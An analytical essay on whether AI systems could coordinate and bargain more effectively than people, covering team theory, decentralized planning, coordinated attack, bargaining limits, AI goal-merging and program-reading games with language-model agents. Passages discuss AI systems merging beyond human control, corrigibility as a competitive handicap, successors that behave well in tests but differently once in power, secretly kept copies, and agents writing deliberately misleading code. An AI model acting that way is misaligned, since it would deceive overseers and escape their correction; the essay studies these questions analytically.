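Some supporters of the asymmetry view go further and argue that people need markets and contracts because their minds are separate. People need prices because nobody can see directly what everyone else wants and can make, and contracts because nobody can look inside another person's mind to check a promise. On this argument, AI systems that could share their thoughts and skills would have no more reason to trade with each other than the two halves of a brain do, so it would be a mistake to assume that they would stay separate.

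The argument is fairly convincing for contracts, because copies that share a goal have no promises to enforce. It is less convincing for prices, because they also help decide where scarce things should go. Suppose an operator has 10,000 useful jobs for its copies but only enough hardware for 1,000. Somebody still has to find out which jobs are worth most, and the copies closest to each job will know most about it. A company could use internal prices for this, as Dai expects merged firms to do. These would be more accurate than ordinary prices, since nobody would gain by exaggerating.

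Dai qualifies his own reasoning with a cautionary tale about using theory to predict the future. Many intellectuals expected central planning to work better on theoretical grounds, and many people in the West later came to favour it when the Soviet economy looked as if it might overtake Western ones.

### Are shared values enough?

Hanson has long doubted that shared values would make coordination much easier. When Dai argued in 2019 that AI systems would coordinate far more easily than people, Hanson replied that the claim seemed implausible on its face, though he was open to argument. Dai quoted Hanson's earlier remark that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination" and asked what besides differing values could get in the way. By his own account, Dai never received an answer.

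The remark comes from *Shulman On Superorgs*, which Hanson wrote eight years earlier about Shulman's emulations. He says that many other factors influence coordination but doesn't list them. He is more concerned with how hard it would be to make minds share values. As Hanson reads him, Shulman thought of a mind's values as a small file that an operator could easily copy into every part of a large system. Hanson doubted that anyone could separate values from the rest of a mind so neatly. Parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, and their values may change as they do, so finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. He also noted that evolution and human organisations have produced strong loyalty in small groups, such as teams, but much less in nations.

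Hanson thought that emulations could get most of the benefits of coordination from property rights, contracts and trade, without sharing values. *Prefer Law To Values* similarly argues that, for robots, a law acceptable to everyone matters more than agreement about values. Dai objects that AI systems able to merge their goals into a compromise would not need such laws. Hanson has since rejected the idea that all AGIs would naturally merge into one system as implausible.

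Hanson's remark about perfect value matching is correct, and the number game is an example. But such an example shows only that agents with the same goal can coordinate poorly, and Dai's argument requires only that this be uncommon or do little harm. Hanson accepted that copies of one trained emulation would coordinate a bit better than other workers, but he saw no particular reason why this should lead to much more coordination on larger scales.

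Shah recalled that the plans of large companies he had worked in were so large and complicated that he couldn't easily understand them, though he didn't disagree with the companies' aims. Explaining such a plan in full might take a lot of communication even if every worker were perfectly loyal.

Dai replied that a company could avoid explaining the whole plan. Hanson had described an arrangement in which each division works like a separate firm, and the chief executive steps in only on the rare occasions when divisions would gain by acting together. A merged company would then need little more communication than the separate firms it replaced. Shah worried that the divisions would no longer compete with outside firms, so nobody could tell which were doing badly. Dai answered that the company could keep separate accounts for each division and close those that lost more than they were worth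 to the rest. By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that conflicts of interest cause much larger losses than other obstacles do, but Dai still had some doubt because of Hanson's remark.

Splitting into divisions works well for a company that owns a bakery and a shipping line. It helps less when thousands of workers are designing one aircraft, because a change to the wing affects the people working on the engines and the landing gear. Those workers have to keep one another informed whichever division they are in, so they still face the difficulty Shah describes.

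Dai also gave Hanson an argument that doesn't depend on any particular ability. Evolution has tried only a small range of possible minds, and AI designers will be able to try many more. Some of these should be much better at coordinating than people, and designers will have reason to look for them because coordination gives a competitive advantage. Dai conceded that designers might have to give up something else they valued to get it. The argument makes it likely that better coordinators will exist eventually, but we can't tell from it how soon they will exist or how much better they will be. The wider range also contains minds that are better at deceiving others, and coordination improves only if the ability to detect deception keeps up.

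Another participant in the 2019 discussion expected a more gradual change. On this view, people have become better at cooperating over the last few centuries, and AI systems will probably continue that trend. They may come to understand the benefits of cooperation better than people do, but only gradually, as their abilities improve.

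## Which limits remain when every agent wants the same thing?

One answer to Dai's question to Hanson is that missing information can hinder coordination. A simple game shows how much worse two agents can do without that information, even when they want exactly the same thing.

### A game with two private bits

Two copies of an AI model, A and B, sit in separate rooms and care only about winning together. A referee tosses two fair coins. A sees the result of one coin as a bit x, which is either 0 or 1, and B sees the result of the other as a bit y. Without contacting each other, A answers with a bit a and B with a bit b. They win if

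a XOR b = x AND y.

XOR is 1 when two bits differ, and AND is 1 when both bits are 1. The copies therefore need to give different answers if both see a 1, and the same answer otherwise. They can agree on a plan before the game starts, and the simplest is for both to always answer 0.

| x | y | To win, the answers must | Result if both answer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | match | win |
| 0 | 1 | match | win |
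| 1 | 0 | match | win |
| 1 | 1 | differ | lose |

This plan wins 75 per cent of the time, and no plan does better. Any plan fixes how A and B each answer a 0 and a 1. To win in the first two rows, A's answer to a 0 must match both of B's answers. To win in the third row, A's answer to a 1 must match B's answer to a 0. All four answers are then the same, so the copies lose when both see a 1. Every plan therefore loses in at least one of the four equally likely rows.

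Choosing a plan at random wouldn't help the copies, because each plan wins at most 75 per cent of the time, so the average can't be higher. *Nonlinear Bell inequality for macroscopic measurements* (2019) includes a proof that random numbers shared in advance don't help either. Physicists call this the CHSH game and use it to study quantum mechanics. Players who share entangled particles can win about 85 per cent of the time, as *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* explains, but AI systems on ordinary computers have no such particles.

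A and B can win every time if A sends B one message. A sends x and answers 0. B then knows both bits and answers x AND y.

Without that message, more loyal or more intelligent copies would have done no better. But the game is unusual in how much each player's right answer depends on what only the other can see. If the referee had asked each copy to repeat its own bit, they would have won every round without communicating. The loss from missing information therefore depends on how closely the agents' jobs are connected.

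### What a message is worth

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory to study groups like this one. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes the members of a team as sharing one goal and having no private goals, though each may observe something different. The problem is to choose a rule for each member that turns its observations into actions, so that the team does as well as possible on average.

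Team theory can calculate how much information is worth. Suppose the two copies earn £1 for each win. They average 75p a round without a message and £1 with one, so the message is worth 25p. They should send it if it costs 10p but not if it costs 30p, even though they will lose a quarter of the rounds without it.

Coordination thus costs 10p a round in one case and 25p in the other, even though nobody shirks or lies. This cost falls as messages get cheaper. If AI systems can exchange information for almost nothing, they will lose almost nothing in games like this one, which supports the asymmetry view.

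Teams can also communicate too much. Under some theories of teamwork, members should make sure they all share certain beliefs, however much communication that takes. Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM, a system for coordinating teams of software agents, tended to send unnecessary messages in many kinds of task, even though it takes the burden of communication into account.

### Planning for more than one agent

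The copies could easily find the best plan for the coin game, because each has only four possible plans, which makes 16 pairs. Longer jobs are much harder. Suppose each copy takes several actions, sees a new bit before each one, and can base each action on all the bits it has seen so far. With two actions there are 4,096 pairs of plans, with three there are about 268 million, and with five there are about 2 × 10^37.

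A single agent also has a great many possible plans, but a planner need not compare them all. It can start with the last action, find the best choice for each thing the agent might have seen, and then work backwards. This doesn't work for two agents with separate observations. In the coin game, when A sees a 1, it must give the same answer whether B sees a 0 or a 1, so the planner cannot choose the best answer for each case.

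*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proved how much harder this makes the problem. (The paper first appeared in 2000, with a fuller version in 2002.) A Markov decision process is a series of choices in which each action changes the situation with known probabilities and may earn a reward. The table compares how hard it is to find the best plan over a limited number of steps.

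| Who acts | Complexity class | Time for an exact solution, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees everything | P-complete | Polynomial |
| One agent that sees part of the situation | PSPACE-complete | Exponential with known methods |
| Two or more agents that each see a different part | NEXP-complete | Probably doubly exponential |

Polynomial time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. Exponential time grows like 2^n, and doubly exponential time like 2^(2^n). When n is 5, 2^n is 32 and 2^(2^n) is about 4 billion. Nobody has proved that planning for one agent with a partial view must take more than polynomial time, but Bernstein and colleagues proved this for two agents with separate views.

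Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a job for two agents. The puzzle is to cover a square floor with tiles, following rules about which kinds may lie next to each other. Two squares are picked at random, and each agent is shown one of them and names a tile for it. The agents fail if they saw the same square and named different tiles, or saw neighbouring squares and named tiles that don't fit together. They can be sure of succeeding only if they have agreed on a valid design for the whole floor. Forty coin tosses are enough to pick two squares from a floor of 1,024 by 1,024, so a job with about 40 steps can require a plan for about a million squares.

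The result applies to people as much as to AI systems, and greater intelligence would not remove it. But it concerns the best possible plan for the hardest problems, and organisations manage with plans that are merely good. Goldman and Zilberstein's *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) reports that even finding a plan guaranteed to be close to the best can be equally hard. It also identifies problems that planners can solve in polynomial time, including some in which the agents are trying to reach a particular goal and neither agent's actions affect what happens to the other or what the other sees. Two Mars rovers may come close to meeting these conditions if they explore separate areas, but not if they push the same rock.

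Communication can remove the extra difficulty altogether. Pynadath and Tambe showed that if agents can share everything they see without penalty, planning for the team becomes PSPACE-complete, as it is for one agent with a partial view. In effect, the team becomes a single agent with many sensors. Their result assumes that every message reaches every member instantly and without errors.

Goldman and Zilberstein found that when each message reduces the team's reward, the worst case is as hard as it was without communication. This is because the penalty might be so high that nobody ever sends a message, so the worst case includes all the problems without communication. If the penalty is small, a team can share everything and do as well as a team that communicates without penalty, apart from the reward it loses by sending messages. For AI systems, the important question is therefore how close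 they can get to instant, complete communication with no penalty.

### Messages that may not arrive

Suppose two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone, so neither will attack unless he is certain that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends a message proposing to attack at dawn, and it arrives. But A doesn't know it arrived, so B sends the messenger back with a confirmation. Now B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so A would have to confirm that, and so on.

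The computer scientist Jim Gray introduced this coordinated-attack problem in 1978. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives a short proof that the generals can never be certain of attacking together. Suppose some procedure did guarantee a joint attack. Whoever sends the last delivered message has to attack without knowing whether it arrived, so the other general must attack even if it doesn't arrive. That message is therefore unnecessary. The same reasoning removes every earlier message in turn until none is left, but then B would have to attack without ever having heard of the plan.

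To be certain of attacking together, the generals would need common knowledge that both are attacking. After the first message, B knows the plan. After the confirmation, A knows that B knows it. Each delivered message adds at most one such level of knowledge, and common knowledge requires infinitely many. Halpern and Moses proved more generally that agents cannot create common knowledge by communicating if their messages might not arrive. They also argue that practical systems cannot achieve it in the strict sense, because nobody can guarantee that separate machines will act at exactly the same moment.

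Agents can still have common knowledge from the start. According to *Common knowledge revisited*, when messages may fail, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have become so without any communication. Copies of one model could begin with a lot of common knowledge, because an operator can give them all the same rules and timetable before they start work. If the timetable tells every copy to switch to a new database at noon on Friday, none of them needs a message to confirm it. But if the operator finds on Thursday night that the switch has to be postponed, the copies depend on messages again.

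In practice, the lack of certainty usually matters very little. Suppose one message in ten goes missing, each independently of the others. General A could send the same message k times and attack whatever happens, while B attacks if at least one copy arrives. The plan fails only if all k copies go missing, which has a probability of 10^−k, or one in a million for six copies. Hardly any real organisation insists on the certainty that the generals in the story demand.

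Repeating a message helps much less if the failures have a common cause. If a storm has washed away the only bridge, the ninth messenger will do no better than the first. An intelligent enemy can be worse, because he can choose which messages to stop. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) analyses a method for this case, in which one general secretly picks a random number from 1 to R and includes it in his messages. Over R rounds, each general tracks how far the exchange of confirmations has progressed and attacks only if it has reached the secret number. The enemy can make the generals disagree only by cutting them off at the right point. Since he doesn't know the number, his chance of doing so is at most one in R.

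Lehnherr and Rajsbaum also proved that no method can guarantee a lower chance of disagreement. To reduce it to one in a million, the generals would need a million rounds, which would take about 17 minutes at a thousand rounds a second. When losses are independent, they would need only six messages. AI teams that expect ordinary faults can therefore almost ignore the coordinated-attack problem, but teams whose network is under attack may not be able to.

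### Delay over long distances

Even a reliable message cannot travel faster than light. The delay is tiny within a building but substantial between planets. It also matters more to a faster agent, which could have done more work in the same time. The last column of the table shows how long a person would have to wait to lose as much work as an agent that works a thousand times as fast.

| Distance | One-way delay at the speed of light | Equivalent wait for a person |
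|---|---|---|
| Across a data centre (300 metres) | 1 microsecond | 1 millisecond |
| Halfway round the Earth (20,000 kilometres) | 0.07 seconds | About 1 minute |
| From the Sun to the Earth (150 million kilometres) | 8 minutes | About 6 days |
| From the Earth to Mars at its farthest (400 million kilometres) | 22 minutes | About 15 days |

These are minimum times, because light travels about a third more slowly in glass fibre than in empty space and network equipment adds further delay. Even so, most human organisations could easily tolerate a wait of a minute, since their members may take hours to answer an email. For agents a thousand times as fast as people, light delay on Earth would matter mainly in work that needs many quick exchanges. Putting the agents that do such work in the same building could reduce the delay.

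Millidge suggests that a mind the size of the Earth would need seconds for each thought. Light could cross the planet in about 0.04 seconds, so his figure is too high if a thought requires only one crossing, but about right if it requires 25 or more, one after another.

Over longer distances, agents have to act before they can hear from one another. *Another Triumph of Locality* (2026) illustrates this with the coin game. The two players are more than 30 light-minutes apart and have five minutes to answer 40 questions. With the best plan, they can expect to get 30 right. They could get all 40 right by exchanging messages, but the first message would arrive more than 25 minutes too late.

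### Does everyone have to talk to everyone?

The limits described so far don't show how coordination costs grow with the number of agents. Atma Anand, a physicist, claims to have proved that they grow roughly with its square. Anand (2025), in *Coordination Requires Simplification*, states that the information needed for coordination is at least

NK log₂(K) (1 − ρ) + [N(N−1)/2] × [d(d+3)/2] × log₂(1/ε)

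bits. N is the number of agents, d is the number of objectives that may conflict, and ε is how precisely the agents must agree. K is the complexity of each agent's internal model in bits, and ρ is the degree to which the agents' models overlap. The last term grows with both the square of N and the square of d.

Anand illustrates the claim with friends splitting a restaurant bill. By his estimate, eight diners with four concerns, such as fairness and how much each can afford, would have to exchange about 1,210 bits. He estimates that a person's working memory holds about 100 bits, so the diners give up and divide the bill equally.

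His numerical example has 100 agents, two objectives and a precision of 0.01. The number of pairs is 4,950, d(d+3)/2 is 5, and log₂(100) is about 6.64, so the last term comes to about 164,000 bits. Anand gives 76,000, less than half of that. His working uses log 200 instead of log 100, but that doesn't explain the difference, because it would give about 189,000 bits. The first term adds about 6,600 bits, so the corrected total is about 171,000.

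The correction leaves the rate of growth unchanged, but the total is still only about 21 kilobytes, or seven or eight pages of plain text. Even if Anand's bound were right, it would hardly limit a team of 100 AI agents. With a million agents, the last term would be about 2 terabytes, or 2 megabytes for each agent. That is easy to store, but each agent might have to read it as text, and 2 megabytes of text would fill several long novels.

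The growth with the square of N depends on the assumption that every pair of agents needs a separate exchange. Anand calculates how many bits it takes to describe one agent's objectives, then multiplies by the number of pairs. He argues that agents who have never interacted cannot know how much they have in common until they exchange full information. That may be a reason for every agent to describe itself to somebody, but it doesn't show that every pair must exchange information separately.

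A central hub could do the same job with far less communication. In Anand's example, each agent's description takes about 33 bits. All 100 agents could send theirs to a hub, which would work out a joint plan and send each agent a reply of similar length. Anand also considers dividing agents into groups, with exchanges between every pair of agents in a group and every pair of groups. The table compares these arrangements without the first term of his formula.

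| Arrangement of 100 agents | Exchanges | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 4,950 | 164,000 |
| 20 groups of five | 390 | 13,000 |
| Hub, with one message each way per agent | 200 | 6,600 |

The hub's total grows in proportion to N. Anand objects that the hub has to process everything it receives, but that amount also grows only in proportion to N. He adds that a hub could fail, and that protecting against this would make the total grow with the square of N again. That would be true if the number of backups rose with N, but three hubs would only triple the total. His remaining objection, that members may send false information, is serious among rivals but much less so among loyal copies that only occasionally malfunction.

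Anand argues that groups lose information whenever somebody has to summarise their members' objectives. He supports this with an extension of Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting rule can combine people's conflicting preferences while meeting certain reasonable conditions. Agents that share a single goal have no conflicting preferences to combine, so this argument doesn't apply to them. They may still lose information when they summarise what they have seen, but for reasons unrelated to Arrow's theorem.

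Anand states his result for agents that differ from one another, so it is a poor guide to identical copies. If their models overlap completely, ρ is 1 and the first term disappears, but the last term doesn't contain ρ, so it stays the same. For 100 copies with one objective, it comes to about 66,000 bits of communication about an objective they already share. Anand argues that even similar agents have to discover that they are similar, but an operator can tell the copies this before they start. They would still have to exchange information about their different circumstances, which the formula doesn't measure.

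Anand supports his theory with the example of Wikipedia, where about 40,000 active editors maintain about 7 million articles and spent an average of 5.8 hours a week on the work in 2015. This shows that coordination takes effort, but not that the effort grows with the square of the number of editors. Forty thousand editors form about 800 million pairs. If they spent all their editing time on one another, each pair would get about one second a week. Most pairs never deal with each other directly, because editors coordinate through the articles, which work much like a hub.

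Anand concedes that successful organisations have probably found ways to avoid doing all of this work. His formula is therefore better read as an estimate of the work coordination would take if every pair had to compare objectives in detail than as a minimum for every team.

### Copies that have seen different things

Copies of a model need different contexts to divide the work, since a hundred copies with the same context would all do much the same job.

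When their contexts do match, copies have an advantage over people. In the experiments where people chose numbers from 1 to 7, large groups failed because nobody could be confident that everyone else would choose 7. Copies that knew they had the same weights and context could expect one another to reason alike, so they could choose 7 with much less risk. A copy can be less sure that the others will reason as it does once they have read things it hasn't.

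Suppose two copies of an AI system are building a booking website. The client tells one of them to write dates with the day first. The other never sees this message and puts the month first, so a guest who books a room for 3 April finds that the hotel expected her on 4 March and has no room for her. The copies have the same goal and skills, and they chose differently only because they had read different messages.

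Copies can, however, share what they have seen. Goldman and Zilberstein showed that agents that can communicate directly need only exchange their observations to coordinate as well as possible. For the copies, a short summary would usually be enough. The first copy could have added one line about dates to a file that both copies read.

Summaries work well when the writer knows what the reader will need. Suppose instead that one copy has learned 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts and another will need one of them, but the first doesn't know which. The first copy has to send all 1,000 bits to be sure of including the right one. If the second copy can ask, it can identify the fact in 10 bits and the first can answer in one. But the second copy has to know that there is something to ask about, and the copy that put the month first had no reason to ask about dates.

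The amount to read also grows with the team. If each of 1,000 copies writes a 200-word summary every hour, a copy that reads them all has to read about 200,000 words an hour, or 1.6 million in an eight-hour day. A person could not do this. An AI system might read that fast, but its context would eventually fill up. The copies could summarise the summaries or search a shared record, but they might miss a detail whose importance nobody had recognised.

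Whether this would limit a large team depends on how much each copy needs to know about what the others learn. If most of what a copy learns concerns one customer or one piece of code, short notes and occasional questions should be enough. If small details often affect distant parts of the project, the copies could spend much of their time reading about one another's work, even if they read very fast.

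## Can AI systems with different goals make and keep bargains that people cannot?

Copies of one model can start work with the same goal, but AI systems that act for different people or companies have different goals and must bargain as people do. Rational parties sometimes fail to strike a deal that would benefit them all, mainly because each side knows things about its own position that it would be unwise to reveal, and because neither may be able to promise convincingly to keep the deal. Courts, contracts and reputations help people with this, but people can't open their minds to inspection or make themselves unable to break a promise. AI systems might be able to do both.

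### Haggling with hidden values

Suppose a woman is selling a bicycle that is worth £30 to her, and a man would pay up to £70 for it. Any price in between would leave both better off. But neither knows the other's figure, so she has a reason to overstate what the bicycle is worth to her, and he has a reason to understate what it is worth to him. If both do this too much, there is no sale.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of bargaining rules can guarantee a sale every time a buyer values an object more than the seller does. Their theorem applies when the buyer and seller can each walk away, their values are private and independent, and they get no money from anyone else. The ranges of their possible values must also overlap, and every value within each range must be possible.

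In the standard example, scaled to the bicycle, each person's value is equally likely to be anywhere between £0 and £100. Under the best possible rules, a sale takes place only when the buyer's value is at least £25 above the seller's. One way to achieve this is for both to name a price in secret and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. The seller's best price is then two-thirds of her value plus £25, and the buyer's is two-thirds of his plus £8.33, as long as each expects the other to price this way. With values of £30 and £70, they name £45 and £55, and trade at £50. With values of £40 and £60, they name about £52 and £48 and there is no sale, although a sale would have gained them £20 in total.

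If every worthwhile sale took place, the average gain over all possible pairs of values would be £16.67. Under the best rules, it is £14.06, or about 84 per cent of that. About 44 per cent of worthwhile sales don't happen under these rules, but they are the ones that would have produced the smallest gains.

An outsider could give both of them a reason to be honest by charging the buyer only what the seller says the bicycle is worth to her, and paying the seller what the buyer says it is worth to him. Neither could then get a better price by lying. But in the first sale the buyer would pay £30 and the seller would receive £70, so the outsider would have to add £40. On average the outsider would have to add £16.67, which is also the average gain from the trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller subsidy is enough.

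Because the theorem covers every possible set of rules, even two brilliant negotiators could average no more than 84 per cent. AI agents might reach that figure more often than people, who may misjudge how far to exaggerate, or give up in irritation. To exceed it, the agents would have to make their values known.

An AI agent could perhaps prove the most it would pay by showing the seller its instructions. An agent told to pay up to £70 would rather keep that secret, because a seller who knew would ask for £69. But an agent with a limit of £35 would gladly prove it, so a seller would suspect any agent that refused of having a high limit and would ask it for more. In the end, most agents might show their instructions. Owners could respond by writing £50 in the instructions when they would really pay £70, and the seller would again not know the real limit. An AI system that bargained for its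 own goals would have no owner to hide the real limit, but it would need some way to prove what those goals were.

The size of the loss also varies from case to case. Suppose the bicycle is worth either £10 or £40 to the seller and either £0 or £30 to the buyer, with each value equally likely. If they agree to trade at £20 whenever both are willing, they will never miss a worthwhile sale. Most real negotiations are more complicated because they cover several matters at once. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, notes that economists have done little work on such negotiations when money changes hands and each side has several pieces of private information. The 84 per cent figure therefore illustrates how private information reduces trade, but it is not an estimate of what AI agents would lose.

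### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight, given that war costs both sides something. In his example, two states can share $100 if they agree on how to divide it, or fight at a cost of $20 each for an equal chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than $30. In general, if p is state A's chance of winning, and c_A and c_B are the two states' costs of war as shares of the prize, both prefer peace when A gets a share between p − c_A and p + c_B.

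Private information can remove this room for agreement. If each state is certain that it would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and they can't both have $80. They could try to compare what they know, but each gains by appearing stronger than it is. A state that explained how it planned to win might also ruin the plan.

States that agree about their odds of winning a war may still fight if one of them can't commit to what it will do later. Suppose two states have $100 to divide this year and another $100 next year, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. State B would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only 10 per cent next year.

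| | State A expects | State B expects |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | $40 | $120 |
| A deal giving B $65 each year | $70 | $130 |
| The best peace B can count on | $100 | $100 |

Both states prefer the deal to war. But by next year B would lose money by fighting, so A could keep the whole $100. B can count on at most the $100 available this year, so it attacks now. Fearon points out that a declining state fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, rather than a later attack. Powell (2006) connects several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power. AI systems could face such shifts more often than states do, because a single upgrade might make a system much more capable.

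In 2019 Dai gave the example of two countries, A and B, which both know that A would have a 90 per cent chance of conquering B in a war, and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead. But if A lost the roll, it could attack anyway, which would raise B's risk of being conquered from 90 to 99 per cent. B could instead surrender and be compensated for giving up its 10 per cent chance of avoiding conquest, but A could then confiscate the compensation.

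Lotteries can work when the parties will need each other's cooperation later. Fearon mentions that Mafia families apparently used them to share out construction contracts without going to war. But future dealings don't deter a party from breaking a promise if the victim won't survive it. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a shoot-out but would most like to shoot the other in the back.

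Dai considers enforcement a bigger problem for people than agreeing on terms. Everyone in a large company might gain from a pact to stop infighting and empire-building, but nobody could enforce it. Another participant in the discussion pointed to quarrels where the main difficulty seems to be dividing the gains, such as two children fighting over a toy or a couple arguing about the dishes. If Dai is right, AI systems would gain a great deal from being able to bind themselves to agreements, even if they were no better than people at haggling.

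### Merging into one system

In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai suggests that AI systems could solve the enforcement problem by merging. Two systems would agree on a compromise between their goals. They would then either both adopt it in a way each could check, or build a successor with the compromise goals and give it everything they control. No separate party would be left to gain by breaking the deal. If the two states in the table could merge this year, A could not take everything next year.

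Suppose one AI system wants forests and another wants telescopes, and together they have 100 units of resources. Each values its project at the square root of the resources spent on it. A successor that pursued both goals with equal weight would spend 50 units on each. With a weight of 0.6 on forests and 0.4 on telescopes, it would spend about 69 units on forests and 31 on telescopes.

The two systems would still have to agree on the weights. The first would like a higher weight on forests, and to get it could exaggerate how well it would do without a merger. So the private information that prevents a sale could also prevent a merger, even though a merger would enforce the bargain. Dai thinks the systems would probably have to look inside each other to set the weights. They may also disagree about facts. If one expects a wet decade and the other a dry one, both may prefer weights that shift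 towards whichever system turns out to be right, since each expects to gain from the shift.

People sometimes do something similar. Noble families arranged marriages to avoid damaging conflicts, and the children inherited from both sides. Dai replies that parents usually hand over their property as late as they can, whereas merging AI systems would hand over theirs as soon as possible.

Critics object that current AI systems contain no list of goals that anyone could average. Whatever goals a neural network has may be spread through billions of numbers that also store its knowledge and skills. Dai answers that two systems could isolate the parts of their networks that judge outcomes, then train a successor to do well on a weighted average of their judgements, without writing their goals out. If some systems' goals were too entangled with the rest of their networks to isolate, he would expect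 systems with separable goals to outcompete them by merging. This assumes that systems with separable goals can be nearly as capable as the others, which is still a guess.

Two systems might also negotiate over a successor's design without isolating any goals, much as two companies agree on the rules of a joint venture. They could test the successor before giving it control, but each side would still need to check that the handover happened as promised. The successor might behave well in tests but differently once it has power, and one of the original systems might secretly keep a copy of itself with its old goals.

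Dai also points out a conflict between merging and human control. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people shut it down or change how it works. A corrigible system seemingly couldn't merge with one that wasn't corrigible, or was corrigible in a different way, because their successor couldn't satisfy both arrangements. The systems under the firmest human control may therefore be the least able to merge. Dai sees this as a problem for AI safety, because such systems might lose out to ones that coordinate better.

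### Agreements between programs that read each other

AI systems could also stay separate and make their promises in a form that others can inspect. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move.

The usual test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use these payoffs:

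| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2 each | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| A defects | A gets 3, B gets −1 | 0 each |

Whatever B does, A gets one more point by defecting, and the same is true of B. Two self-interested players therefore both defect and get 0, although they could both have had 2 by cooperating.

Tennenholtz's solution was a program now known as CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. When both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, so both cooperate and get 2. Suppose A secretly switches to a different program, hoping to get 3 by defecting while B cooperates. The texts no longer match, so B's CliqueBot defects, and A gets 0 if its new program defects or −1 if it cooperates. Neither player can gain by switching, so their agreement holds without a court, a second round or any concern for each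 other.

An extra space in the other program's text is enough to make CliqueBot defect. In 2014 Barasz and colleagues described programs that respond to what another program will do instead of how its text is written. One program of this kind, DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one.

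When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, each program's decision seems to depend on the other's. A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves this. Suppose a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it had a proof. By the theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both copies will cooperate. If it had a proof, both copies would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists, and the copies find it and cooperate. The limit on proof length complicates the argument, but Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that the copies still cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs.

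Programs that sound friendlier may do worse. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, because the same reasoning produces a proof of defection. Duclaux and colleagues proved, and checked by computer, that CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot while DupocBot defects. Even an honest summary of a program's policy can therefore be a poor guide to what the program will do.

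Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight programs in which those with higher payoffs became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still stable in theory. With a different set of ten programs, 97.5 per cent of populations ended in full cooperation. These results depend on which programs the researchers included, and all of them were far simpler than a neural network.

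Letting programs read each other's code doesn't solve the problem of choosing terms. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone, including very unequal bargains. Suppose two companies submit programs to divide £100, and each program rejects anything less than £60 for its owner. The programs reach no deal, even though each reads the other's code perfectly.

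### Language models as players

Until recently, people had to write the programs for these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models read and write them.

The researchers first tested whether models could predict how a program would behave. They gave the models 239 programs that people had written for repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84 per cent when they replaced every name in the code with meaningless text. Models found it harder to judge programs that made some choices at random. At 88 per cent accuracy, an agent would misjudge about one program in eight, though newer models would probably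 do better.

The researchers then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, an agent could study the program its opponent had used in the previous stage before writing a new one. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their own payoff. Others had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group could deceive whenever it helped. One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the other, players collected coins on a grid and lost two points whenever the opponent took a coin of their colour.

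The cooperative agents mostly wrote programs that defended against the opponent's tactics. They lost only a moderate amount to the other two types, and the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. In a simulation of long-run competition based on the average payoffs, both cooperative and deceptive agents could survive in the prisoner's dilemma. In the coin game, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over.

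The agents' programs also directly inspected their opponents' code during play most often in the first stage, and far less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents moved towards simple strategies that repay cooperation with cooperation, which people also use. Much of the cooperation in the later stages may therefore have come from repeated dealings rather than readable code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier study in which agents trained by trial and error failed to settle on cooperation, even though they could see each other's inner workings.

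The experiment is encouraging evidence that language models can use readable programs, but it covers only two simple two-player games. Strategies for the prisoner's dilemma are also common in the text that models learn from. Neither game involves agreeing on a price, so the results are weak evidence about whether models would get closer to the best possible outcome in the bicycle sale.

### Can one system trust what another shows it?

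In all these games, the organisers make sure that the program a player shows is the one that plays. Outside the laboratory, an AI system could show a rival one program and run another, or show its real code but write it so that readers misunderstand it. The deceptive agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment were the only ones that often wrote code mainly to mislead the other side. As a remedy, both parties could give their programs to a third party that runs them in public view. The agents would then depend on an outside enforcer, as people do, although it may be easier to check which program is running than whether a person has kept a promise.

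Honest disclosure can also leave the party that discloses with a worse deal. If a supplier's agent could read a shop's purchasing program, it could work out the highest price the program would accept and charge that.

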